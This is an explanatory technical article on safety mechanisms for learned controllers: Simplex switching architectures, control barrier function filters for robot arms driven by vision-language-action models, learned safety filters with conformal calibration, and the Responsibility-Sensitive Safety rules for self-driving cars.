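In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues let the decision module return control to the network, which they retrain while the backup is in charge. They tested this on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake, and they added a 0.2-metre safety distance and 0.01 metres for parts of obstacles that its sensors might miss. At full speed, the backup therefore takes over if the network's next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It stops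 the rover, turns it in a safe direction and drives off. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. This larger threshold helps prevent control from switching back and forth at almost every step.

While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands that the rover doesn't carry out. A simulator works out what each command would have done, and training penalises any that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. After about 71,000 of these updates, Phan and colleagues ran the network without its backup from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100 before the updates, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped less, presumably because few of those samples came from the situations the network handled badly.

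The choice of training examples also mattered. In a separate test on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks on the backup's corrected commands and others on their own mistakes, with a penalty. When run without the backup, the networks trained on corrections proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while the penalised networks did so in none. A policy that is corrected throughout training but never penalised for its mistakes may therefore be unsafe without the backup.

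The safety proof still holds after the network is retrained because it doesn't depend on the network. It does depend on the backup, which may have few options. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup can only turn the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. The decision module must therefore reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it, even though the patient's blood sugar may still be normal.

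### Checking a stored plan instead of proving the backup

Proving in advance that a backup is safe can be very difficult for a machine as complicated as a fighter aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the need for such a proof by checking the backup's plans during operation, so neither controller has to be correct.

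The decision module always holds a stored plan, a sequence of commands that will keep the machine safe indefinitely if it carries them all out and then repeats the last one. For a car, the plan might be to steer to the roadside and stop. At each step:

1. The policy proposes one command.
2. The backup proposes a complete plan that begins with that command.
3. The module simulates the plan. If it is safe, it replaces the stored plan.
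4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module removes that command unless it is the only one left.

If the new plan is safe, the machine executes the policy's command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old plan, which the module has already checked. The proof is again by induction. The first stored plan is safe, the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe one, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the machine executes its first command. The proof requires a correct check and an accurate model of the machine, but a backup that produces bad plans can only make the machine fall back on its stored plan more often.

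Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a large circle, all flying towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The untrusted controller flew each aircraft straight across the circle, which would have made them collide. The backup used the compressed ACAS Xu networks. Those networks give advice about one intruder at a time, so each aircraft ran them against every other aircraft and followed the advice about the closest. The initial stored plan had all the aircraft flying in clockwise circles.

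The module rejected any plan that brought two aircraft within 1,500 feet of each other or took an aircraft outside the limits of the model, for example into a stall. The plan also had to end with every aircraft flying nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft moving apart on straight courses at constant speed will never approach each other again, so this condition covers the rest of the flight.

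| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With fifteen, the aircraft circled the centre as if it were a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

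These results come from simulations in which the module's model matched the simulated aircraft exactly. A gust of wind would eliminate a margin of half a foot, so a real system would need a larger distance or a check that allows for uncertainty. Mehmood and colleagues tried such a check on a simpler problem with seven robots. For each robot, the module calculated a region containing every position the robot might occupy at each step, instead of a single path. This calculation took about 2 milliseconds. When the robots' speeds were uncertain, the regions grew with time because a stored plan does not react to errors. Larger regions would make the module reject more plans.

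Computing time is another limit. The F-16 model ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A single laptop simulating fifteen aircraft in turn would cover about 7 seconds of flight in each two-second control step, and a plan that gets every aircraft past the others may need to cover more time than that. The aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plan, but they might circle for a long time.

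### When the computer or the sensors fail

A proof about switching assumes that the decision module keeps running. Neural networks usually run under a large operating system such as Linux, on graphics processors whose response times vary. If the decision module shares that computer, a crash or delay caused by the network could stop the module too, which is a common-cause failure.

One solution is to run the network and its backup on separate computers, but a small robot may not have room or power for two. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put both on a single chip and separate them with a hypervisor, a small program that gives each side its own processors and memory. One side runs the network under Linux. The other handles the sensors and motors and runs the backup and safety monitor, under a simpler operating system with predictable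 timing. If the network's command arrives late, the monitor can treat it as unsafe and switch to the backup. Nesti and colleagues tried this on a pendulum and a wheeled rover. A fault in the shared chip or hypervisor could still disable both sides.

Faulty sensors can make the backup itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that makes Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs, for instance by testing whether values are in a reasonable range, and it must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Withholding the recovery is sensible when an alert pilot can fly without the system. In a driverless vehicle, a backup that switched itself off would leave the learned policy unprotected, so the vehicle would need another response, such as stopping while enough sensors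 still worked.

If switching to the backup always means full braking, a policy that keeps approaching the limit will make the vehicle jerk repeatedly, which wears out parts and upsets passengers. Filters that correct commands continuously, which some robot arms use, avoid this but need more computation.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

The US Air Force has also let agents trained by reinforcement learning fly a real fighter, the X-62A, which is an F-16 modified for testing flight software. The agents first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent at any time, and DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft while the software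 flew it.

The safety pilots did much of the work of a decision module and backup controller. Software that replaced them would have to protect against several dangers at once, including the ground, other aircraft and the edge of the permitted airspace. Separate backups for each danger are easier to verify, but they can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its airspace, this design may pull up first and cross the boundary. A single backup that handles all the dangers together could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Their example of a combined backup is a system for fighters that covers both ground and air collisions, so that an aircraft flying low does not dodge another aircraft by diving into the ground.

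## Barrier filters on robot arms run by vision-language-action models

Switching to a backup controller works badly for a robot arm in a kitchen. The arm operates within centimetres of things it must not hit, so the backup would take over constantly. A safety filter instead corrects individual commands while the policy continues to control the arm. Since late 2025, several research groups have put such filters between vision-language-action models and the arms they control. The filters come with a safety proof, but the proof depends on the positions of obstacles, which these robots estimate using cameras and neural networks.

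### The barrier condition

Most of these filters use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot approaching a fixed obstacle, *h* can be the gap minus the smallest gap the engineer will accept. The filter then permits only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When *h* is large, the robot may approach quickly. As *h* shrinks, so does the permitted speed, and at *h* = 0 the gap may not shrink at all.

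Suppose the gap is 1.0 metre, the required gap is 0.2 metres and α is 1 per second. Then *h* is 0.8, and because the obstacle stands still, *h* falls as fast as the robot approaches. The condition therefore caps the approach speed at 0.8 metres per second. If the policy keeps commanding 1.5 metres per second, the filter initially sends 0.8. After one second, *h* and the speed cap have both fallen to about 0.29. After three seconds, the robot is 4 centimetres short of the 0.2-metre limit and moving at 4 centimetres per second.

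The proof that *h* stays positive is short. The condition keeps d*h*/d*t* + α*h* from ever being negative. Multiplied by e^(α*t*), that sum is the rate of change of *h* × e^(α*t*), so this product never falls, and

*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) × e^(−α*t*).

A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, whatever action the policy outputs. A larger α slows the robot less but leaves less room for error. With α = 10, the filter would leave the example's speed of 1.5 metres per second unchanged until the robot was 15 centimetres from its limit.

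A barrier function is valid only if the robot has a command that satisfies the barrier condition in every safe state. The gap alone works for an arm whose motors reach a commanded speed almost immediately. But a delivery robot that brakes at a limited rate *a* needs a function that includes its speed, such as 2*ad* − *v*² from the braking inequality, because full braking then always satisfies the condition.

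### The smallest correction

A robot moves in several directions, and the filter should leave harmless motion alone. At each step it solves a quadratic program, which finds the permitted command with the smallest squared difference from the policy's command. If **n** is the direction towards a single fixed obstacle and **u**ₚ is the velocity the policy proposes, the answer is

**u** = **u**ₚ − max(0, **n**·**u**ₚ − α*h*) **n**.

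In the example, the filter reduces the forward speed from 1.5 to 0.8 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed at 0.4. A command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged. Each additional obstacle or protected part of the robot adds one linear inequality, and a standard solver finds the nearest command that satisfies them all.

Sometimes no command satisfies the constraint. Suppose α is 1, *h* is 0.3 and a person's hand moves towards the arm at 1.5 metres per second. The arm would have to retreat at 1.2 metres per second, so if its top speed is 1 metre per second, the program has no solution. Two objects closing in from opposite sides can cause the same failure at lower speeds. The theorem does not cover such cases, so the designer has to decide separately what the robot will do.

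### Finding the obstacle

The filter needs data on each object's position and shape, and on whether the arm should avoid it, because an arm picking up a bowl must be allowed to touch it.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS as the first to combine barrier functions with vision-language-action models. At the start of a task, a general vision-language model uses the instruction and the camera image to name the one object most likely to be in the way, for example "red milk carton". A detector draws a box around that object, and depth cameras turn the contents of the box into a cloud of 3D points. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the cloud. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and *h* measures the separation between the two.

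Their theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if each ellipsoid completely encloses the object it represents. This condition is hard to meet because the software removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the cloud's centre, which could include the points on a jug's handle.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with an obstacle placed near the target object or in the arm's path. They ran each of its 32 scenes 50 times, varying the object positions. The policy, a widely used vision-language-action model called π0.5, avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs without a filter and 68.9% with AEGIS. Task completion also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked obstacles into positions that blocked its target. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

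The safety gain has replicated well. Three other groups later ran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO with small changes to the set-up and measured avoidance rates between 65% and 73%.

### Obstacles that move and arms that have elbows

AEGIS locates one obstacle once and protects only the gripper. Three filters from 2026 relax these limits in different ways.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats every object except the current target as an obstacle. A segmentation network outlines each object at the start. The software uses depth images to fit an ellipsoid to each one, then updates the ellipsoids' positions at every step. The filter identifies the target from the policy's internal activity. In π0.5, one attention head, a component that weights different parts of the image, consistently gives most weight to the object the arm is heading for. Reading this head takes less than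 a millisecond. The filter treats every object as an obstacle if none clearly gets the most weight, and makes an emergency stop if no safe command exists.

This method avoids a slow call to another model, but it makes the filter depend on the policy it is supposed to check. If π0.5 mistakenly steers the arm toward a wine glass, the attention head will probably mark the glass as the target, and the filter will not protect it.

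Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protect the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. Their filter finds the hazard much as AEGIS does, from a named object, a detector and depth images. It then tracks the hazard with optical flow, which calculates how small patches of the image have shifted and takes little compute, and moves the hazard's ellipsoid every five steps.

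*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) represents obstacles with an occupancy map instead of ellipsoids. The map is a grid of small cubes, each marked as free or occupied using data from depth sensors. The software then computes *h* by solving Poisson's equation with *h* fixed at zero on every obstacle surface. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 1 metre and a second derivative of −2, the solution is *h* = *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero at both walls and highest midway between them. In three dimensions, the equation gives a smooth function around obstacles of any shape.

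The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points across the whole arm and any object it holds. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points so that no obstacle can slip through the gaps. Covering the whole workspace with a 1-centimetre grid would take about 262 milliseconds per update, too slow for moving obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues use a 3-centimetre grid with a finer one around the task, which takes 8.5 milliseconds.

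All four groups tested their filters with π0.5 in simulation:

| Filter | Obstacles | Protected parts | Runs with a collision, without and with filter | Tasks completed, without and with filter | Completed without collision, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | Gripper | 82.9%, 31.1% | 57.8%, 67.5% | – |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | Gripper | 76.3%, 26.9% | 69.4%, 69.1% | 21.4%, 55.8% |
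| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Five kinds of motion, one still | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 65.6%, 27.3% | 62.9%, 61.4% | 29.4%, 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | Whole arm and held object | 76.9%, 8.8% | 49.1%, 55.5% | 18.3%, 52.1% |

Readers cannot rank the filters by comparing rows, because the groups count collisions differently. Agarwal and Raghunathan count a collision in any run where the hazard moves more than a millimetre. If only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard counts, the multi-link filter cuts the collision rate from 53.9% to 13.2%.

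Comparisons within each study are more informative. The baseline for the attention-guided filter was a filter that had perfect knowledge of the obstacle at the start but never updated it. When obstacles moved, the arm collided in 70.8% of runs with the baseline and 26.9% with the attention-guided filter, which tracked them. When obstacles stood still, the baseline did slightly better, with collisions in 20.8% of runs compared with 27.4%.

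The Poisson filter, which has wider coverage than AEGIS, cut collisions from 27.0% to 8.8% under the same rules, but the share of tasks completed without a collision was about the same (54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for the Poisson filter). In most cases where the Poisson filter prevented a collision, the robot didn't finish the task. When the filter ignored the object the robot was holding, collisions rose to 23.3%.

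There is less evidence from physical robots. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran a small arm through four tasks while a person carried a hazard across its path. With the filter, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs and completed 11 placements. Without it, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs and completed 13 placements. Wilkinson and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. In the continuous trial they describe, *h* stayed positive at every link and the arm finished the task twice. Their software lets the arm grasp the banana by clearing the map inside the detected boxes around the banana and the bowl, so a person's finger inside one of those boxes would presumably be unprotected too.

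### When the measured gap is wrong

Suppose the robot is again 1.0 metre from an obstacle, but its sensor overstates the gap by 0.3 metres. The filter receives a distance of 1.3 metres, computes *h* = 1.1 and, with α = 1, permits 1.1 metres per second. The filter's condition is met at every step of the approach, yet the robot hits the obstacle when the measured gap is 0.3 metres and *h* is still positive, at 0.1. The impact speed is 0.1 metres per second with α = 1, and would be 1 metre per second with α = 10, the value in both AEGIS and the multi-link filter.

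If an engineer knows that the sensor never overstates the gap by more than 0.3 metres, requiring a measured gap of 0.5 metres restores the proof. But the robot will then stop half a metre away whenever the sensor is right, which would make an arm useless among cups and plates. Nobody can state a worst error in metres for a neural detector, because it may miss the object or find the wrong one. In 6 of 624 runs with the multi-link filter, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter guarded a different object.

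Small errors in the hazard's position do limited damage. On the still scenes, Agarwal and Raghunathan shifted the hazard's ellipsoid and measured how much of the reduction in collisions remained. After a shift of 2.5 centimetres, 92% remained, and after 5 centimetres, 73%. The real perception software's typical error was about 2 centimetres. Outdated positions did more damage. When the hazard moved 5 centimetres after the filter had recorded its position, only 28% of the reduction remained.

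Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions that AEGIS fails to prevent mainly to perception, and also to the unprotected parts of the arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan's results suggest that perception is only part of the explanation. In the test where the hazard moved farthest from its starting point, the arm with the multi-link filter collided in 22.4% of runs when the filter relied on cameras, and in 18.4% when the simulator gave it the hazard's exact shape and motion.

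The remaining collisions probably have several causes, because the deployed filter departs from its theorem in many ways. It corrects commands 20 times a second, but the proof assumes continuous correction. It predicts the motion of the wrist and forearm only approximately, leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, and omits the hazard's own speed from the barrier condition. When the program has no solution, the filter carries out the policy's original command, so it gives no protection when the arm is most constrained. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the drop in collisions as an empirical result. Park and colleagues likewise call their simplified *h* a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

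### Safe but stuck

The rule of changing each command as little as possible can leave a robot stuck, which engineers call a deadlock. Suppose an obstacle stands directly between the gripper and its target, and the policy commands 1 metre per second straight ahead. Once *h* reaches zero, the filter removes the forward motion, which was the whole command. Moving left or right would be safe, but either is farther from the policy's command than standing still, so the program outputs zero velocity. The next camera image looks the same, the policy repeats its command, and the arm stays where it is.

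An arm that gets past the obstacle may end up in a position that is rare in the policy's training data, which can lead to the compounding errors of imitation learning. Hu and colleagues observed this when AEGIS pushed the gripper unusually high. The policy then behaved erratically and failed to resume its task.

These failures are common. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests, 39% of filtered runs ended with no collision and no completed task, compared with 5% of unfiltered runs. On the still scenes, Agarwal and Raghunathan found that the share rose from 1.5% without the filter to 21.9% with it. Some of these runs are correct refusals, because the policy sometimes tried to pick up an object it was not supposed to touch.

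In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a planned route to guide the filter around an obstacle. π0.5 predicts several actions at a time, so the software can add them up to estimate the gripper's path. If the path enters the obstacle's ellipsoid, the software generates one route to the left and one to the right, each with points for entering the detour, leaving it and rejoining the original path. It scores both routes for clearance, progress, length and deviation from the policy's plan. The quadratic program then chooses a command by minimising its distance from the policy's command plus a weighted distance from a command towards the next point on the better route.

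In the deadlock example, suppose the route command is 1 metre per second to the left and the two distances have equal weights. The program now chooses half a metre per second to the left, so the arm moves. The barrier condition is still a strict requirement, so a badly chosen route can waste time but cannot override it.

The measured benefit of route guidance is small so far. It raised the share of runs that completed the task without a collision from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7%. That is 8 more runs out of 320 (10 per task at each of two difficulty levels), which could easily be chance. Results improved on tasks with varied target objects and worsened on those with varied goals.

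Another option is to apply the barrier condition while the policy is still generating its actions, so that the whole planned movement can be adjusted to avoid the obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 82.8% avoidance and 81.6% task completion on SafeLIBERO with this approach, better than a filter that corrects one action at a time. However, the safety mechanism is less modular because it has to work inside the policy's action generator.

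### Hazards that distance does not capture

A filter based on gaps treats a full cup the same as an empty one. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) list other hazards of this kind in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, such as toppling an object indirectly, destabilising a stack or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. There is no known formula for *h* in these cases, so they train a network to estimate it.

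Training starts from a failure function, which is negative when something has already gone wrong, for example when liquid is on the table. The quantity the filter needs is the value of a state, meaning the lowest point the failure function would reach if the robot acted as safely as possible from then on. For a state *s* it satisfies

*V*(*s*) = min{ failure function at *s*, best *V* reachable in one step }.

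A full cup that is already tipping over has a negative value before any liquid leaves it, because no action can prevent the spill. If the failure function and the value were exact, the states with a value of at least zero would form an invariant set.

Tabbara and colleagues train a network called a critic to estimate this value for each proposed action. The critic receives the safety rule as text along with the camera images, so the same filter can protect different objects when the rule changes. If the critic scores the policy's action above a small margin, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the software samples alternatives, some from a network trained to act safely and some by making small random changes to the policy's action. Of the alternatives that score above the margin, it picks the one closest to the policy's action.

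In simulated tasks that involved moving objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks, the filter reduced violations and partly transferred to rules absent from its training. But there is no longer a proof about the physical world, because either the critic or the failure function may be wrong. The researchers tested eleven vision-language models as judges of whether an image shows a violation, and using one as the failure function would let its mistakes define what counts as safe. The filter also uses π0.5's image and language encoder. If the policy uses the same encoder, both may miss an object that the encoder fails to represent, which would be a common-cause failure.

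### Calibrating a learned filter

Conformal prediction is a statistical way to allow for such errors. For example, it can use 99 past cases in which the critic predicted a safety value, sorted from the smallest overestimate to the largest. If the next case comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that the critic will overestimate its value by no more than the 90th error in the list. If that error is 0.2 and the critic now predicts 0.5, the filter can treat the value as 0.3.

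A moving robot breaks the assumption, because each state depends on the last and conditions change. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust the allowance during operation. Let *p* be the share of steps on which the designer will tolerate an error larger than the allowance, and *p*ₜ the share the filter currently uses to set it. After each step,

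*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ + λ(*p* − *m*ₜ),

where *m*ₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it did not. With *p* = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers *p*ₜ by 0.045 and makes the filter more cautious, while each success raises it by 0.005. The two balance at one miss in ten.

The resulting theorem needs no assumption about where the data come from. If *p*ₜ starts at 0.1, the share of misses over *T* steps differs from 10% by at most 0.95/(0.05*T*). This bound is 19 percentage points after 100 steps, which is too loose to be useful. It falls to 1.9 points after 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds at 20 steps per second. In two simulated driving tasks, the method produced fewer violations than a learned filter with a fixed threshold.

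Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and it is much weaker than the barrier theorem. It limits only the average rate of misses, so the misses could all come in a row. It also compares the critic's prediction with a value computed one step later from the same critic and a learned failure function. If both networks consistently fail to detect a glass, the filter may record no misses while the arm knocks the glass over. A bound from miles driven is expensive to obtain, but it is based on real crashes. The method also does not certify the safe policy that the filter switches to.

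### Hitachi's separate stopping device

In industry, stopping too often is also a problem. Mynavi News reports that on 15 September 2026 Hitachi announced what it calls guardrail technology for AI that controls machinery in factories, energy systems and railways. During design, software organises a system's specifications into a graph of its equipment, functions and controls. The graph supports a hazard analysis and yields a list of safety constraints, which engineers express as conditions on stopping margin, speed, acceleration and distance to obstacles.

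In Hitachi's design, a filter based on control barrier functions checks each of the AI's commands against the conditions during operation and corrects it as little as necessary. If no correction is enough, a safety device on a system separate from the AI stops the machine. This provides a fallback for the case in which the multi-link filter executes the policy's command unchanged.

Hitachi simulated an automated vehicle system operating among people and found 89% fewer excessive stops than with a conventional emergency-stop method. This is evidence that the machine would keep working, but it does not show how often the machine would fail to stop when it should. That depends largely on the separate device and on whether it detects people independently of the filter. If both relied on the same faulty sensor, the device would also overestimate the distance by 0.3 metres.

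## Formal driving rules and the second stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

A filter on a robot arm treats a moving hand as an obstacle with a position and a speed. On a road, most obstacles are other drivers, and any of them could swerve into a car that has no room to escape. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway with vehicles on all sides. The car can do nothing to rule out a collision, and it can be sure of never being in that position only by not driving at all.

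The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore aimed to guarantee only that a car will never cause a collision. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is based on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver allows for the car ahead braking hard, but not for it stopping instantly, and RSS puts numbers on assumptions like these.

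They wanted a proof because test driving could not realistically show that a car met their target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their estimate of the human rate. They calculated that this would take about 30 billion miles.

### Five rules and the proper response

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
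3. Don't insist on your right of way. A green light does not entitle a car to drive into one that is stuck in the junction.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a collision without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, RSS defines a safe following distance. Suppose the rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *w*. The front car may suddenly brake at a rate of up to *B*. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may even accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The safe distance is the farthest the rear car could travel before stopping, minus the shortest distance in which the front car could stop:

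*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*,

or zero if this is negative.

For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It travels 10.25 metres while responding, reaching 21 metres per second, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres, or two seconds.

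When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *B*.

The proof is by induction, as it was for the Simplex switching rule. When the gap stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to stop the rear car in time. The rear car therefore either restores a safe gap or stops without contact, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. Braking is the backup controller here, but the proof also assumes a limit on what another driver will do.

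Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS defines a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are unsafe. The proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. A car that drifted towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and one that closed in from behind must brake. In traffic, a car works out its response to each vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. These limits never conflict, partly because RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches from behind. Such a requirement could conflict with braking for a car ahead.

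Rules of this kind can be more flexible than a ban on crossing the centre line, which would leave a car waiting in front of a large puddle. RSS lets a car use the oncoming lane as long as it and any oncoming car would have room to stop, and it requires the car on the wrong side to brake harder. If both cars travel at 10 metres per second, with the response time and acceleration used above, and the car on the wrong side brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the other at 2, they need a gap of about 56 metres.

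Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision can occur if all road users comply with these rules, a result they call "utopia". The proof covers road users who cannot see each other, because a car approaching a blind corner must allow for hidden traffic moving at any reasonable speed. But it assumes that everyone's brakes work and that everyone judges distances correctly.

### How much the braking figures matter

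The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. The table keeps the other values from the example. The last column shows how many 5-metre cars could pass along one lane in an hour if each kept exactly the safe distance.

| Braking of the rear car (m/s²) | Hardest braking of the front car (m/s²) | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
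| 4 | 10 | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| 4 | No limit | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 8 | 8 | 12.8 m | 4,040 |

With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still.

An optimistic value can be dangerous. Suppose the software assumes that the rear car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and so keeps a gap of 22 metres, but worn tyres limit its braking to 4 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 12 metres per second.

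Errors about the front car's braking can do less harm. If the software keeps a 40.4-metre gap and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car could hit it at about 6 metres per second, but only if the rear car accelerates during its response time. If it holds its speed, it stops about 40 centimetres short.

### Objections to RSS

The most common objection to RSS is that a car can avoid blame without avoiding harm. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS lets the car drive past at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, but the pedestrian is still hurt. RSS also does not account for harm without a collision, such as the falls on the bus in Tallinn.

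Supporters reply that no car can prevent every collision. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), by an outside group, agrees that ruling out every situation in which others could hit the car is neither possible nor meaningful. The fifth rule also requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes, but only once the situation is dangerous and only if the car has a manoeuvre that respects its limits towards everyone else. The car therefore does not have to slow down beforehand for a pedestrian who looks distracted.

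A second objection is that a company could choose parameter values that let its cars drive faster. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set the values. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, is a step in that direction. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of safety models must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains the purpose with the question of whether to assume that someone could jump sideways into the road at any moment, or to assume only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable.

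The IEEE working group behind the standard says that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The group published separate guidance, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to find suitable values for the assumptions. Two companies could therefore consider the same list of assumptions, choose different values, and keep very different distances.

IEEE 2846 also excludes perception errors, as does the RSS proof. The proof assumes that the cars' true positions and speeds are known, so, like the proof for a barrier filter, it fails if a sensor overstates the gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites later work that tries to account for uncertain perception.

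Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that at least two independent sensing subsystems should detect every object. They claimed that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing to their target of one death per billion hours. By itself, 100,000 hours without a failure supports an upper limit of only about 3 failures per 100,000 hours. Reaching the target requires multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate subsystems, which is valid only if they fail independently.

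The practical worry is that the car will be too cautious. If it leaves a 40-metre gap in dense traffic, other drivers will move into the gap and the car will have to keep dropping back. Mobileye argues in *Vision Zero* (2019) that RSS allows agile driving and still gives formal guarantees when everyone complies. The table partly supports this, since a car that can reliably brake at 8 metres per second squared needs a gap of only 12.8 metres. But the guarantee at that gap holds only if the car can brake that hard, which depends on its tyres and the road surface.

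In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), logicians raised the more technical complaint that the original paper expresses its rules as equations of motion without formalising them logically, so nobody can systematically derive what they imply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly fills this gap. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, to formalise the rules for driving along a lane and prove that the cars do not collide. Its translation of the model into Python preserves the proof, which reduces the risk of errors in implementing the rules.

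### Two driving systems in one car

RSS does not depend on how a planner works, so engineers can use rules like it to check a learned planner's output. A validation layer is a component that checks each planned path before the vehicle follows it. NVIDIA, which makes the computer and driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses a related design with two complete driving systems. It describes an end-to-end AI stack that does the core driving and a parallel "classical" stack that adds redundancy and guardrails. The classical stack has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning.

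The CLA has a Level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it, as with Tesla's FSD. The learned stack uses Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented in January 2026. Huang said that it was trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). The version released to researchers, which Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists among NVIDIA's new products, has 10 billion parameters. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that smaller versions are meant to run in the car, with the large model as their teacher.

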